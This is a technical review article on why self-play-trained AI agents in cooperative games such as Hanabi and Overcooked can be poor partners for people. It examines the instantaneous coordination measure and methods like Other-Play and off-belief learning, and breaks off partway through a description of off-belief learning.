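# AI teammates whose move-by-move coordination people cannot follow

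## Cooperative games, self-play and the claim at issue

Researchers use cooperative games to study how well an AI agent works with a partner. Both players share one score, so each does best by fitting its moves to the other's. Agents can learn to coordinate closely with one another and still be poor teammates for people. One suggested reason is that some agents rely heavily on short-term coordination, responding to each of their partner's moves in turn, in a way that a human partner cannot follow or use.

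The suggestion comes from *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a study in which 241 people played the card game Hanabi. Each person played with two of eight AI agents and rated them. The researchers compared these ratings with measurements from games the agents had played among themselves. One measurement was instantaneous coordination, the mutual information between one player's move and the other player's next move (roughly, how much easier it is to guess the reply once the move is known). Any-Play and HolmesBot had the highest values, and people rated both poorly. The researchers wrote that this pattern "may mean" that the two agents rely on short-term coordination "in ways that humans are unable to understand and work with". They called this a continuing problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning that aims to involve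 people, citing *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) and *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021).

This claim appears in a single sentence of an appendix, and some parts of it are better supported than others. The explanation of the ratings is hedged with "may", but the statement that the problem continues is not. The two cited papers support something close to that statement, namely that agents trained only with copies of themselves tend to play badly with partners they have never met. But neither paper's case rests on instantaneous coordination, so they are not evidence that a high value identifies the agents people cannot follow. HolmesBot is also an awkward example, because a programmer wrote its rules by hand, so joint training did not make it a poor partner. Siu and colleagues added that it was unclear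 how the measure would carry over to other settings.

### Training with a shared reward

A reinforcement learning agent tries moves over a very large number of games, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the moves that brought more of it. A rule-based agent, by contrast, follows if/then statements that people wrote in advance, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory explains in a lay account of its Hanabi research. In a cooperative game, both players receive the same reward. Training produces a policy, the rule the agent uses to turn what it has observed into its next move. In most recent work, a neural network encodes the policy, and its designers cannot tell what a given move is supposed to convey just by inspecting the network.

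Developers usually train such an agent by self-play, in which one learning program controls both players and improves them together. Self-play produced the programs that beat the best people at chess and Go. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that an opponent who departs from best play in those games only helps the agent, whereas a teammate who does the unexpected can badly hurt both players' results.

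The word self-play also names a test in which a finished agent plays with a copy of itself. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) warn against confusing this test with self-play training. Let $V(\pi, \pi')$ be the average final score when a player with policy $\pi$ teams up with a player with policy $\pi'$. Self-play training searches for a $\pi$ that maximizes $V(\pi, \pi)$, and a self-play test reports that value. Cross-play pairs the agent with a partner it did not train with, whose policy $\pi'$ may come from a different algorithm or from a second run of the same algorithm, started from different random numbers. Human-play pairs the agent with a person, whose policy is not given by any formula.

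The training objective does not include $\pi'$, which matters when a game has several good solutions. Hu and colleagues use the example of driving, where everyone can keep left or everyone can keep right. Each is a convention, meaning one of several equally workable ways to coordinate that works only if both partners use it. Suppose that two drivers score 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 if they meet head-on. An agent trained in self-play will settle on left or right, and it scores 1 with its own copy either way. Two agents from separate runs score 1 together only if both runs settled on the same side. If each run is equally likely to settle on either side, their average score is 0.5.

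People face the same difficulty and often get round it. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, observe that people reasoning separately can find compatible policies in many coordination problems, while separately trained self-play agents often end up with incompatible ones. (Zero-shot coordination means cooperating at a first meeting with an independently trained partner; the older and broader field of ad hoc teamwork concerns unfamiliar teammates in general.)

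A real game involves many such choices, and they depend on one another. A trained agent keeps no list of "conventions"; people watching it use the word for regularities they see in its play. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) call the word a convenient abstraction when it describes learned policies.

### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, which Bard and colleagues proposed as a standard problem for AI research. Siu and his colleagues use the two-player form in their experiments. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5 in each colour. The players hold five cards each and work together to build one pile per colour, from 1 up to 5. Unusually, each player sees their partner's hand but never their own.

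The pair starts with eight hint tokens and three bombs. On each turn a player must give a hint, discard a card or play one. A hint uses up a token. The player names a colour or a number and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches it, so a player can say "these two are blue" but not "play this one". Discarding a card recovers a token. A player can play a card with or without knowing what it is. If the card comes next in its colour's pile, it stays on the table; if not, it goes to the discards and the pair loses a bomb. Completing a pile also recovers a token. After playing or discarding, the player draws a new card.

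The game ends when the pair loses its third bomb, when all five piles are complete, or when each player has had one more turn after the deck runs out. The score is the sum of the top cards on the piles, at most 25. Under the published rules, a pair that loses all its bombs scores 0. In much of the research, including the work of Hu and colleagues, such a pair keeps its points, which makes some averages hard to compare between papers.

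Hints are scarce. Giving the colour and number of all 25 useful cards, one fact about one card at a time, would take 50 hints. One hint can cover several cards, but Bard and colleagues calculate that a pair can give at most 29 in a game: the eight it starts with, up to 17 recovered by discarding, and four from completed piles. Good players therefore make a hint convey more than it literally states. For example, a player who learns that a card is red, but not its number, can infer that their partner probably wouldn't have used a hint on it unless it was playable, and so plays it. Bard and colleagues say that beginners reason this way in their first game. Plays and discards can convey information in the same way, since both players see them and can ask why the other chose that move.

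A person can make this inference because the hint was given for a reason they can work out. Agents trained together do not need such a reason. Carroll and colleagues mention a trained Hanabi agent that used the hints "red" and "yellow" to indicate that its partner's newest card was playable. The code works perfectly when the agent plays with a copy of itself, but it fails with a person, who draws ordinary conclusions about red cards until they work out the code. Two trained agents can misread each other just as badly. Hu and colleagues describe an agent that hinted a particular colour to make its partner discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second.

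Hanabi therefore mainly tests whether partners can read each other's signals. The rules forbid talk and gesture, which is partly why Siu and colleagues chose the game. A person judging an unseen teammate has little to go on except its moves and the score.

### Overcooked

The other main test is a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, which Carroll and colleagues built for research on coordination. Two players control cooks who share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both players 20 points, and they try to make as many deliveries as they can before time runs out. At every step a player moves one square, stays put, or uses whatever is directly in front, such as to pick up a dish. Strouse and colleagues replaced the onions with tomatoes and had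 people play one-minute games of 300 steps, or five steps a second.

Unlike in a game with hidden cards, a human player here sees the whole kitchen, including their partner. The difficulty is deciding who does which job and who gives way, and the balance between these problems varies by kitchen. One kitchen is so cramped that the cooks constantly risk blocking each other. Another puts them in separate rooms, where one can only pass ingredients and dishes across a counter and the other can only cook and serve, so they cannot collide, but neither can deliver a soup alone. A third is a ring-shaped corridor, where the driving problem recurs. The cooks can both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise, but they block each other if they choose different directions.

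Carroll and colleagues noticed that agents trained with themselves usually expected movement in one direction around that ring for a given part of the task. When a person came the other way, the agents kept running into them until the person moved. The researchers offer this as an impression from watching the games, not as a measured result, but it shows that understanding an agent is different from working well with it, a distinction that the phrase "understand and work with" hides. A person may see that the agent will keep going clockwise and still find it a nuisance to work with. This failure to give way can be very easy to see in Overcooked, so a bad result there is weaker evidence of an unreadable partner than a bad result in Hanabi might be.

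### Score, understanding and preference

Experiments measure separately whether the pair scores well, whether the person understands what the agent is doing, and whether the person wants it as a partner. A good result on one measure does not always come with a good result on the others, though one might expect people to like a teammate they win with and to win with a teammate they understand.

In a 2021 experiment by Siu and colleagues, 29 people played Hanabi with two agents without knowing which was which. The agents were Other-Play, trained by reinforcement learning with a method meant for unfamiliar partners, and SmartBot, which is rule-based. The scores did not differ significantly, but the players clearly preferred SmartBot. Ross Allen later told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that performing well and being trusted or preferred are "two separate problems". His colleague Jaime Peña recalled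 that one participant found SmartBot dumb but workable.

Strouse and colleagues found a similar split in Overcooked. They compared several agents, including one trained with an imitation of human play and one trained within a population of other learning agents. Human partners delivered about as many soups with either, but preferred the one trained with the imitation. Neither result shows whether understanding made the difference, since people may dislike an agent because they cannot follow it, or because they follow it and think its moves are bad.

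That ambiguity also affects the claim itself. Siu and colleagues asked their players in 2025 whether they understood the agent's intentions, but the claim rests on a teamwork rating that adds this answer to five others, about the quality of the teamwork, whether the agent understood the player, trust, predictability and how the team would do in future. A low total could come from a player who was baffled by the agent or from one who understood it well enough but had no faith in it.

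The evidence on the claim comes from mathematical arguments, games between agents, and games with people. Mathematical arguments can explain why training with copies produces arbitrary conventions, but not how often people cannot follow them. Researchers can easily run thousands of games between agents, which can establish that an agent fails with unfamiliar partners. However, people reason about a partner and adapt to it, so they may do better or worse than another machine would. Games with people measure scores and opinions directly but seldom isolate why a partnership went wrong. Only the 2025 experiment compares instantaneous coordination with human ratings, and because its eight agents differ in many other respects, it can reveal a correlation but not what caused it.

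## What instantaneous coordination measures

Instantaneous coordination (IC) is a statistic that researchers compute from a record of moves. Let $a_t^A$ be player A's move on turn $t$, and let $a_{t+1}^B$ be player B's move on the next turn. Written out in full, the mutual information between these two moves is

$$\mathrm{IC} = I(a_t^A;\,a_{t+1}^B) = \sum_{x}\sum_{y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

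Here $p(x,y)$ is the share of all move-and-reply pairs in which A made move $x$ and B replied with $y$. Similarly, $p(x)$ is the share in which A made $x$, whatever the reply, and $p(y)$ is the share in which B replied with $y$ to any move. When B's replies have nothing to do with A's moves, $p(x,y)$ equals $p(x)p(y)$ for every pair, so every logarithm is zero and so is IC. The variety of each player's moves limits how high IC can be, so a player who always makes the same move has an IC of zero with everybody.

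Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). Siu and colleagues do not name their unit, but it is probably the nat. They report an entropy, a measure of variety, of 2.912 for the moves of RandomBot, an agent that picks legal moves at random. A random player's entropy should be close to the maximum, which for twenty possible moves is 3.00 nats, or 4.32 bits.

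Nobody knows the true probabilities, so researchers estimate them by counting. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, set out the procedure for messages and the actions that follow them. They keep a table with a row for each message and a column for each action, and add one to the matching cell whenever a pair occurs. At the end they divide every cell by the total. If $n(x,y)$ is the count in a cell, $n(x)$ and $n(y)$ are the totals of its row and column, and $N$ is the number of pairs, the estimate is

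$$\widehat{\mathrm{IC}} = \sum_{x}\sum_{y} \frac{n(x,y)}{N}\,\log\frac{N\,n(x,y)}{n(x)\,n(y)}$$

with empty cells counting as zero. In two-player Hanabi the table has 20 rows and 20 columns, hence 400 cells. Moves from every stage of every game go into the same cells, and the table keeps no record of the cards, the piles or the hint tokens at the time.

The formula also depends on whether the agent under study moves first or replies. The procedure in Lowe and colleagues returns a separate value for each player, while the definition in Siu and colleagues does not specify which role the rated agent takes. The role matters to the claim about unreadable teammates because an agent that responds closely to its partner's last move differs from one whose own moves determine what its partner does next.

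### A code with two hints

Suppose A hints either red or yellow, and B then plays or discards the newest card. A hints red when the card is playable, which is half the time, and yellow otherwise. The team earns a point for every correct reply. If B always follows the code, the hint-reply pairs split evenly between two cells of the table, red-then-play and yellow-then-discard. Each cell contributes $0.5\log_2(0.5/0.25) = 0.5$, so IC is 1 bit, the maximum for two equally common replies.

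Now let B follow the code 90% of the time. In 100 turns, B correctly plays 45 times and correctly discards 45 times, and each kind of mistake happens five times. The sum becomes

$$2\times 0.45\log_2\frac{0.45}{0.25} + 2\times 0.05\log_2\frac{0.05}{0.25} \approx 0.76 - 0.23 = 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

A lapse of one turn in ten therefore removes almost half of the IC.

If the pair had instead used the opposite code, with yellow for a playable card and red for a useless one, the filled cells would move to the other corners of the table, but IC would still be 1 bit and the pair would score just as well. Someone who had learnt the first code would get every reply wrong. That person's IC would also be 1 bit, because a partner who consistently reads a code backwards is as predictable as one who reads it correctly.

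| B's reply to A's hint | IC | Correct replies |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the code | 1 bit | 100% |
| Follows it 90% of the time | 0.53 bits | 90% |
| Ignores the hint and chooses at random | 0 bits | 50% |
| Follows it 10% of the time | 0.53 bits | 10% |
| Always reads it backwards | 1 bit | 0% |

IC thus measures how much one move depends on the other, whether or not the players attach the same meaning to a move or play well. In the experiment on human preferences, IC is even further from measuring shared meaning or success, because its values came from games without human players.

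IC also depends on how the moves are labelled. The twenty moves of two-player Hanabi are five colour hints, five number hints, five cards to play and five to discard. A label such as "play the third card" records the card's position in the hand but not its colour or number. Suppose one player hints at the one playable card by naming its colour, and the partner plays it. If the card is equally likely to be in any of the five positions, the partner's replies to each colour hint are spread evenly over the same five labels. IC is then zero, even though the partner understood every hint.

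Carroll and colleagues mention a trained agent that hinted red or yellow to mean that the newest card was playable. If players keep their cards in order of age, the newest card is always in the same position, so the reply always has the same label. IC is then high, provided that other hints bring other replies. The suspicion about high IC therefore has some basis, since a fixed, arbitrary code can raise IC more than an ordinary hint that a person would understand at once. But human habits can also raise IC when they tie a reply to a position in the hand. Siu and colleagues describe two common habits that do this: hinting at a newly drawn card to have it played immediately, and discarding the oldest card that no hint has touched.

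### Where the measure came from

IC began as a sign of success. It comes from Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who wanted agents to affect each other more. They trained groups of five agents in two games about collecting apples. Unlike the players in Hanabi, each agent had its own score, and the group did badly if everyone was greedy. The researchers added a bonus for influence to the ordinary reward. For agent $k$ at time $t$, the bonus was

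$$c_t^k = \sum_{j\neq k} D_{KL}\!\left[\,p(a_t^j \mid a_t^k, s_t^j)\;\big\|\;p(a_t^j \mid s_t^j)\,\right]$$

where $s_t^j$ is the situation as agent $j$ sees it, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first distribution gives $j$'s likely moves in view of what $k$ actually did. To obtain the second, the program replaces $k$'s move with others that $k$ might have made in the same situation, works out how $j$ would respond to each, and averages the results. In the two-hint code, B is certain to play after red but plays only half the time on average over both hints, so A earns 1 bit of influence.

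Jaques and colleagues prove that this bonus, averaged over $k$'s moves, is the mutual information between the two agents' actions given the situation, $I(a^k; a^j \mid s)$. Conditioning on the situation separates the bonus from IC, which pools all situations. The bonus compares responses within one situation, with the other agent's memory also held fixed.

Agents with the bonus collectively scored 190 points in *Cleanup* and 1,073 in *Harvest*, compared with 89 and 485 for agents with a standard learning algorithm. In *Cleanup*, where agents must clean a river before apples will grow, one agent developed a signal from its own movements. It crossed the map only when it was going after an apple and otherwise stood still. A neighbour that could not see the apples could infer whether there was one from whether this agent was moving. Jaques and colleagues call this a binary code and compare it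 to the waggle dance of bees.

A person watching the game could probably work out what the signal means in a minute or two, because the agent walks towards apples to collect them. An agent can therefore have high influence through a signal that outsiders can read.

Jaques and colleagues used IC in a second experiment, in which the agents could also send each other symbols over a separate channel. They used two versions to examine what the agents had learned. One is the mutual information between an agent's symbol and another agent's next action, and the other is the mutual information between the first agent's action and the second agent's next action. They averaged over all the steps of a game and then took the highest value for any two agents. Siu and colleagues merged the two versions, since a hint in Hanabi is both a message and a move.

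Jaques and colleagues caution that both versions cover only two consecutive steps. Neither version detects a message that takes several symbols to deliver and changes the listener's behaviour only once it is complete. Hanabi has plenty of coordination that spans more than two steps. A player may learn from a hint that a card is a 5, keep it safe for twenty turns and play it at the end, but this does not add to the dependence between the hint and the next move.

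IC can also be low when coordination comes in brief bursts, because the calculation pools all steps. The agents trained with the influence bonus had high IC only when Jaques and colleagues restricted the calculation to steps with at least average influence. An agent's influence rose above its own average on fewer than 10% of steps. In the two-hint code, if B follows the code on one turn in ten and otherwise chooses at random, B's replies agree with the code 55% of the time, and IC is about 0.007 bits. So on the few turns that decide a game, an agent could send a private signal that people cannot follow and still have an IC near zero.

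In this research, agents that were more influenced by messages also earned more reward. Across 100 combinations of settings and random starts, the correlation was 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*. But these agents had learned alongside the senders, and the correlation does not carry over to a newcomer.

### Dependence without a signal

A rule of the game can make replies predictable even when nobody is signalling. For example, two players could play a small game with Hanabi's rules for hint tokens but only one token, and ignore each other's behaviour. If the token is available, they toss a coin to choose between hinting and discarding. If it is not, they have to discard.

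The next player always discards after a hint and hints half the time after a discard. In the long run, a third of all moves are hints, and the pairs hint-discard, discard-hint and discard-discard are equally common. The entropy of the replies is 0.918 bits. Knowing the previous move reduces this to an average of 0.667 bits, so IC is 0.25 bits, about half the figure for the partner who followed a real code 90% of the time. A full game of Hanabi starts with eight hint tokens, so the rule matters only when few are left.

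A common cause has a similar effect. Suppose that both players hint on 90% of their moves in the first half of a game and 10% in the second, and that neither pays any attention to the other. Their moves are independent within each half. But if a researcher pools the halves, a hint means that the game is probably in its first half and that another hint will probably follow, so IC is 0.32 bits.

One player can have a real effect on another without sending it a message. In a test of their influence bonus, Jaques and colleagues shut one agent in a box that only the other could open. An agent with ordinary training never opened the box, but one trained with the bonus opened it in 88% of games. Measured influence jumped when the other agent opened the box, simply because the trapped agent could then move about.

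*Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (Grupen, Lee and Selman, 2022) contains a case of misleading IC. Three pursuers chase one evader on a map whose edges wrap around, so an agent that leaves on the right returns on the left. The pursuers are slower than the evader and have to surround it. They can see where their teammates are but cannot send messages. They began training with a speed advantage and were gradually slowed, and the trained team caught the evader even at half its speed. Three alternatives, including a version of the same agents that could not see each other, already failed at 80% of its speed.

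Grupen and colleagues used IC to test whether the pursuers were exploiting the information in each other's positions. Their trained team reached 0.375 bits per time step, and no alternative exceeded 0.15. The team's score also rose as the pursuers became slower and the task harder, and the researchers concluded that the team relied heavily on this information. The results show how closely the pursuers' moves were linked, but not whether a human teammate could have joined in, because no person took part in the chases.

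One of the alternatives was a "greedy" strategy in which each pursuer runs straight at the evader and ignores its teammates. Its IC should have stayed flat, but it rose slightly at low speeds. Grupen and colleagues looked at the chases and found that the greedy pursuers sometimes formed a triangle around the evader by accident. One triangle lasted 60 time steps, with the evader zigzagging in the middle until a gap opened. The pursuers' moves were related because all three were reacting to the same evader, which the researchers call "phantom coordination". The increase was far below the trained team's values, so it barely weakens their main comparison, but it confirms that players' moves can depend on each other even when the players ignore their teammates.

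### Signals that pooling hides

Lowe and colleagues constructed an example of the opposite error. Two players each choose between two actions, and a table of payoffs determines what they earn. Each round uses a new table of random payoffs, which both players see. The first player always announces its action truthfully. The second player picks the best response to that action, so it makes full use of the announcement.

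The listener's best reply to an announcement depends on the table, so the best reply to "I will take action 1" may be action 1 in one round and action 2 in the next. Over many random tables, the two replies are equally common after either announcement, and IC computed from the pooled counts is therefore zero in expectation. Within a single table, the best reply can still depend on the announcement. It differs between the two announcements in half of all tables and is the same in the other half. If the announcements are equally likely, IC computed separately for each table averages half a bit.

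This weakness matters a good deal in Hanabi, where a hint's meaning changes with the piles on the table and the cards in the hand. Siu and colleagues note, in discussing another measure, that there are far more things to communicate than there are moves, so good communication in Hanabi has to depend on context. A skilled pair that adapts its signals to the situation can have a lower IC than a crude pair with one fixed code. Siu and colleagues expected people to prefer agents in the middle of the range.

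The pursuit games may contain another example. One alternative that Grupen and colleagues tested was a hand-written strategy called Pincer, which uses the positions of each pursuer's teammates to recalculate that pursuer's place on a circle around the evader. Pincer pursuers respond to their teammates by design, yet their IC stayed at or below 0.15 bits, probably because the right adjustment depends on the layout of the chase, much as the best answer depends on the payoffs.

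### Listening and causal influence

Lowe and colleagues distinguish two parts of communication, positive signalling and positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, and positive listening if some message from another agent makes it behave differently than a blank message would. They acknowledge that these definitions are very loose, and treat both signalling and listening as matters of degree.

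Signalling can arise even when the other agent cannot use the messages. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on the game with random payoffs and measured how much an agent's message revealed about its own next action. With two actions each, the figure was 0.20, against 0.001 for random messages, so anyone inspecting the agents would have concluded that one was announcing its plans. When the researchers repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before it reached the other agent, the figure was again 0.20.

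They traced the relationship to the network's design. The same internal layers produced both the action and the message, so situations that called for the same action tended to produce the same message. When separate networks produced the action and the message, the figure dropped to 0.03. What looks like a code in an agent's behaviour can evidently be just a by-product of training.

A positive IC is not sufficient evidence of listening, although Lowe and colleagues regard IC as a measure of listening and treat a positive value as sufficient. Both players in their game see all the payoffs, so the speaker's message and the listener's action can each follow from the payoffs even if the listener ignores the message. The stage-of-the-game example has the same problem.

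They propose the causal influence of communication as a better test of listening. The researcher holds everything in a single game fixed except the message, substitutes each possible message in turn, and records the probabilities of the listener's actions. The researcher then computes the mutual information between message and action for that game alone, weighting each message by how likely the speaker was to send it, and averages the results over many games. In the trained pairs, this measure confirmed that almost no agents were listening. The lowest possible published value is the natural logarithm of the number of messages, or 1.386 for four messages. In games where each agent had two actions, the average was 1.408, and 89% of the values were within 2% of the minimum.

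Conditioning on the state, which here means calculating within each game and then averaging, fixes two separate problems. It keeps opposite responses from cancelling out, and it removes the effect of a common cause if the state includes that cause. In the game with a single hint token, IC falls from 0.25 bits to zero when the researcher separates turns with a token from turns without one.

Intervening on the message removes even common causes that the researcher has not thought of, because the experimenter's choice of message does not depend on the stage of the game or anything else. Intervention alone would not have solved the token problem, because replacing a hint with a discard changes what the next player can do, so the replies would change even though no message had passed.

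The repairs are hard to apply to Hanabi. Full game positions rarely recur, so a researcher working from records would have to group turns by something simpler, such as the number of tokens left. Substituting messages is awkward because a hint is a true statement about real cards. Changing "red" to "yellow" would give the partner different facts, even if the players shared no code. Siu and colleagues left out causal measures for related reasons. These measures require imagining other ways the game could have gone and assume a free channel for messages, so the researchers would have had to modify their version of Hanabi.

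Neither repair deals with the person who reads the code backwards. Replacing red with yellow changes that person's reply every time, so the causal influence is a full bit even though every reply is wrong. To learn whether a partner has understood a signal, a researcher has to compare the reply with the signal's meaning or ask the partner to predict the agent's next move.

### Too few games

Estimates of mutual information from small samples are too high on average. If two fair coins are tossed together twice, there is a one in four chance that both change between the first toss and the second. The coins then appear perfectly related, and the estimate is 1 bit. Otherwise it is zero. The average estimate is therefore 0.25 bits, although the coins have nothing to do with each other. Random unevenness in the counts looks like dependence, and because the estimate can never be negative, no errors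 below zero balance those above.

For two unrelated players with $r$ and $c$ possible moves, the expected excess is roughly $(r-1)(c-1)/2N$ nats when the number of games, $N$, is large. With 1,000 test games and tables of 4 by 2, 6 by 4 and 10 by 8, the formula predicts 0.0015, 0.0075 and 0.032. Lowe and colleagues, who used random messages as a control, reported 0.001, 0.008 and 0.016. The first two values are close to the predictions, but the third is half the predicted value, which could happen if the agents hardly ever chose some of their eight actions.

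The Hanabi table has 400 cells, so it needs much more data. The formula gives an excess of 0.18 nats for 1,000 pairs of moves and 0.018 for 10,000. A researcher can estimate the excess by shuffling the replies among the moves and recalculating IC, since any IC that remains is an artefact.

The number of pairs also depends on how long an agent's games last. Siu and colleagues had each pairing play 125 games, but HolmesBot, one of the two agents with the highest IC, tended to have short games, so its IC may contain more of this error than most other agents' ICs. The error is unlikely to explain HolmesBot's high IC, because RandomBot had the shortest games and its IC was only 0.023.

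## Why self-play produces signals that outsiders misread

Two pairs of agents can have the same IC even if a stranger could learn one pair's signals in a minute and could never learn the other's. The difference lies in where the signals came from. Researchers have approached it by asking how a newcomer should fit into a team and how to train agents that newcomers can fit in with.

### Joining a team without preparation

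Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, challenged researchers to build an agent that works well with teammates it has never met. Their opening example is a group of strangers in a park who rush to help an injured cyclist. They all want the same thing, but nobody knows who has a phone or who can give first aid, and some do not share a language.

The paper also proposes a way to compare two candidate agents, using a set of tasks and a pool of possible teammates. The tester draws a task, draws teammates from the pool who can together reach a minimum expected score, and removes one of them at random. Each candidate in turn takes the missing member's place and attempts the task with the rest of the team. After many draws, the candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for those tasks and that pool. Because the original team could reach the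 minimum score, a poor result reflects how well the newcomer fits in.

The candidate knows the kind of task and the pool of possible teammates, but not which teammates it has drawn. If the pool is infinite, the candidate may know only a few limits, for example that no teammate moves faster than two metres per second. It also cannot reprogram its teammates, so it has to adapt to them. A person who plays Hanabi with a trained agent is in much the same position, and also does not know what sorts of agent the pool contains.

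Adjusting can include teaching. Stone and colleagues describe a game in which two players take turns pulling the arms of a slot machine with three arms. The teacher knows what each arm pays on average and can pull any of them. The learner can pull only the two worse arms and always chooses the one with the better average so far. The teacher sometimes does best by giving up the best arm for a turn to show the learner which of the other two pays more. The learner needs no code to get information from this move, because it sees the payoff.

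In zero-shot coordination, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, both the agent and its partner are trained with a method meant for playing with strangers. Several designers agree on a learning algorithm, each uses it separately, and their agents then play together for the first time. The agents cannot study each other beforehand, and their policies stay fixed during the game. An ad hoc agent, by contrast, may have to play with partners that were not designed to work with strangers, though it can usually learn about them during play.

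### The lever game

Hu and colleagues explain the problem using a game for two players who cannot talk. Each player pulls one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, the team receives its payoff, which is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other. Otherwise, the team receives nothing.

A pair trained together settles on one of the levers with a reward of 1.0, and a small accident early in training can decide which. If both players happen to pull lever 4 slightly more often than the others, pulling it earns slightly more on average, so training makes them pull it even more often. Another pair may settle on lever 7 in the same way. Game theorists call this an equilibrium selection problem because neither player in either pair would gain by changing levers alone, and both levers give the same reward.

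If separate runs are equally likely to settle on each of the nine levers worth 1.0, two agents from different runs match one time in nine, so their expected score is $1/9 \approx 0.11$. Two agents that both pull the 0.9 lever always score 0.9. Hu and colleagues ran the game with 30 random starts. Their self-play agents scored 1.0 in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. Agents trained with the Other-Play method scored 0.9 both in training and with agents from other runs.

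The 0.9 lever is a good choice only if the partner is likely to choose it too. Suppose the partner pulls it with probability $q$ and otherwise pulls one of the other nine at random. The 0.9 lever then earns $0.9q$ on average, and any particular 1.0 lever earns $(1-q)/9$, so the 0.9 lever is better once $q$ exceeds about 0.11. But with a partner trained by self-play, $q$ is zero. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an ad hoc agent designed for a pool of self-play agents would therefore choose at random among the 1.0 levers. It would match one time in nine, whereas the ideal agent for zero-shot coordination would never match.

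A person's choice is harder to predict, because people seldom have to choose between options with no labels. Hu and colleagues mention Thomas Schelling's question of where to meet a friend you have lost in New York. People can often answer it because some places stand out to everyone. If the levers stood in a row, two people might both pull the one at the end. The theory of zero-shot coordination deliberately excludes labels of this kind, and with them one of the main ways people coordinate with strangers.

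### Other-Play

The nine 1.0 levers are interchangeable: a designer could shuffle their names without changing the game. Hu and colleagues call such a relabelling a symmetry. Hanabi's colours are interchangeable too, and there are $5! = 120$ ways to rearrange them. Other-Play trains an agent to score well with a partner that follows the same policy under a random relabelling. If $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries, and $V$ is the average score as before, the objective is

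$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\; V\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

where $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the policy, and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the second player's part with its labels changed by $\phi$. Ordinary self-play is the special case in which $\phi$ never changes anything. A policy of pulling one particular 1.0 lever is worth only $1/9$ under this objective, because the relabelled partner pulls any of the nine with equal probability. The policy of pulling the 0.9 lever keeps its full value.

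In Hanabi, the training program randomly recolours the cards for each agent in every game, so one agent may see red where the other sees blue. This makes a code such as red for "play" and yellow for "discard" useless. If those were the only colours, the agents would see them swapped in half of the games. The partner would get every reply wrong in those games and every reply right in the rest, which is no better than ignoring the hints.

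Other-Play scrambles the colours during training, but codes that treat all colours alike survive. Hu and colleagues found an Other-Play agent that used every colour hint to make its partner play the fifth card. If colour and number hints were equally common, and a number hint never led to that reply, the IC between hints and replies would be at least 1 bit. But nobody told only that a card is blue could work out that the hint means "play your fifth card". Codes that give numbers private meanings can also survive, because Other-Play doesn't scramble the numbers, since each pile has to start at 1.

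Hu and colleagues examined these codes by tabulating how often each reply followed each hint over 1,000 self-play games. The calculation of IC uses the same kind of counts, but the researchers compared the tables of two agents that had played poorly together to find where their replies differed. This comparison can reveal that two agents use opposite codes, which IC cannot. With enough games, a researcher could also compare an agent's table with a person's.

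Treutlein and colleagues found a more basic gap in the method. Hu and colleagues had argued that Other-Play was the best possible algorithm for zero-shot coordination, but they assumed that only one policy maximizes the objective. Treutlein and colleagues constructed a two-round game in which two policies do. In each round, each player pulls one of two levers, and the team gains 1 if they choose the same lever and loses 1 if they do not. Each player sees what the other pulled before the second round.

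The players can only guess in the first round. If they match, they can match again by following either of two rules: both repeat their lever, or both switch to the other one. If they miss, they guess again. Each rule gives an average total of 0.5 when both players follow it, since the pair matches in half of the games and is then sure of another point. But if one player repeats and the other switches, every first-round match is followed by a miss, and the average is −0.5. In the experiments, separate Other-Play runs learned the two rules equally well and were often incompatible with each other.

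IC is about 0.19 bits in all these pairings, even though one pair gains half a point and another loses half a point. A player who repeats pulls the lever that the partner pulled in the previous round 75% of the time, and a player who switches does so 25% of the time, but both percentages give the same IC.

Treutlein and colleagues repaired the algorithm by adding a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains several policies, scores them with a fixed function that all the designers share, and keeps the one with the highest score, so the designers tend to choose compatible policies. The researchers prove that this is optimal for the problem as Hu and colleagues had set it up, but then argue that the problem itself needs changing. The function in their experiments was a neural network with random settings, and sharing it is another arbitrary agreement made in advance. They would prefer designers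 to share only general ideas, without code, parameters or random seeds. "Repeat whatever worked" is one such idea, and a person might well think of it, but Treutlein and colleagues admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

### Off-belief learning

Arbitrary codes come from a circle in self-play training. What a hint means depends on when the partner gives it, and when the partner gives it depends on how the other player will respond. Many combinations of hints and responses fit together, and accidents of training determine which one the agents learn. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, broke the circle by fixing the interpretation of past moves before training the policy. Their method works as follows:

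1. The designers choose a base policy $\pi_0$, usually one that picks legal moves at random.
2. On each turn, the agent estimates what it cannot see, such as its own cards in Hanabi, as if $\pi_0$ had made every past move.
3. The program draws a possible hand from this estimate and works out how well each legal move would turn out if both players followed the new policy, $\pi_1$, from then on.
4. Training shifts $\pi_1$ towards the moves with better results and repeats the process until the policy settles.

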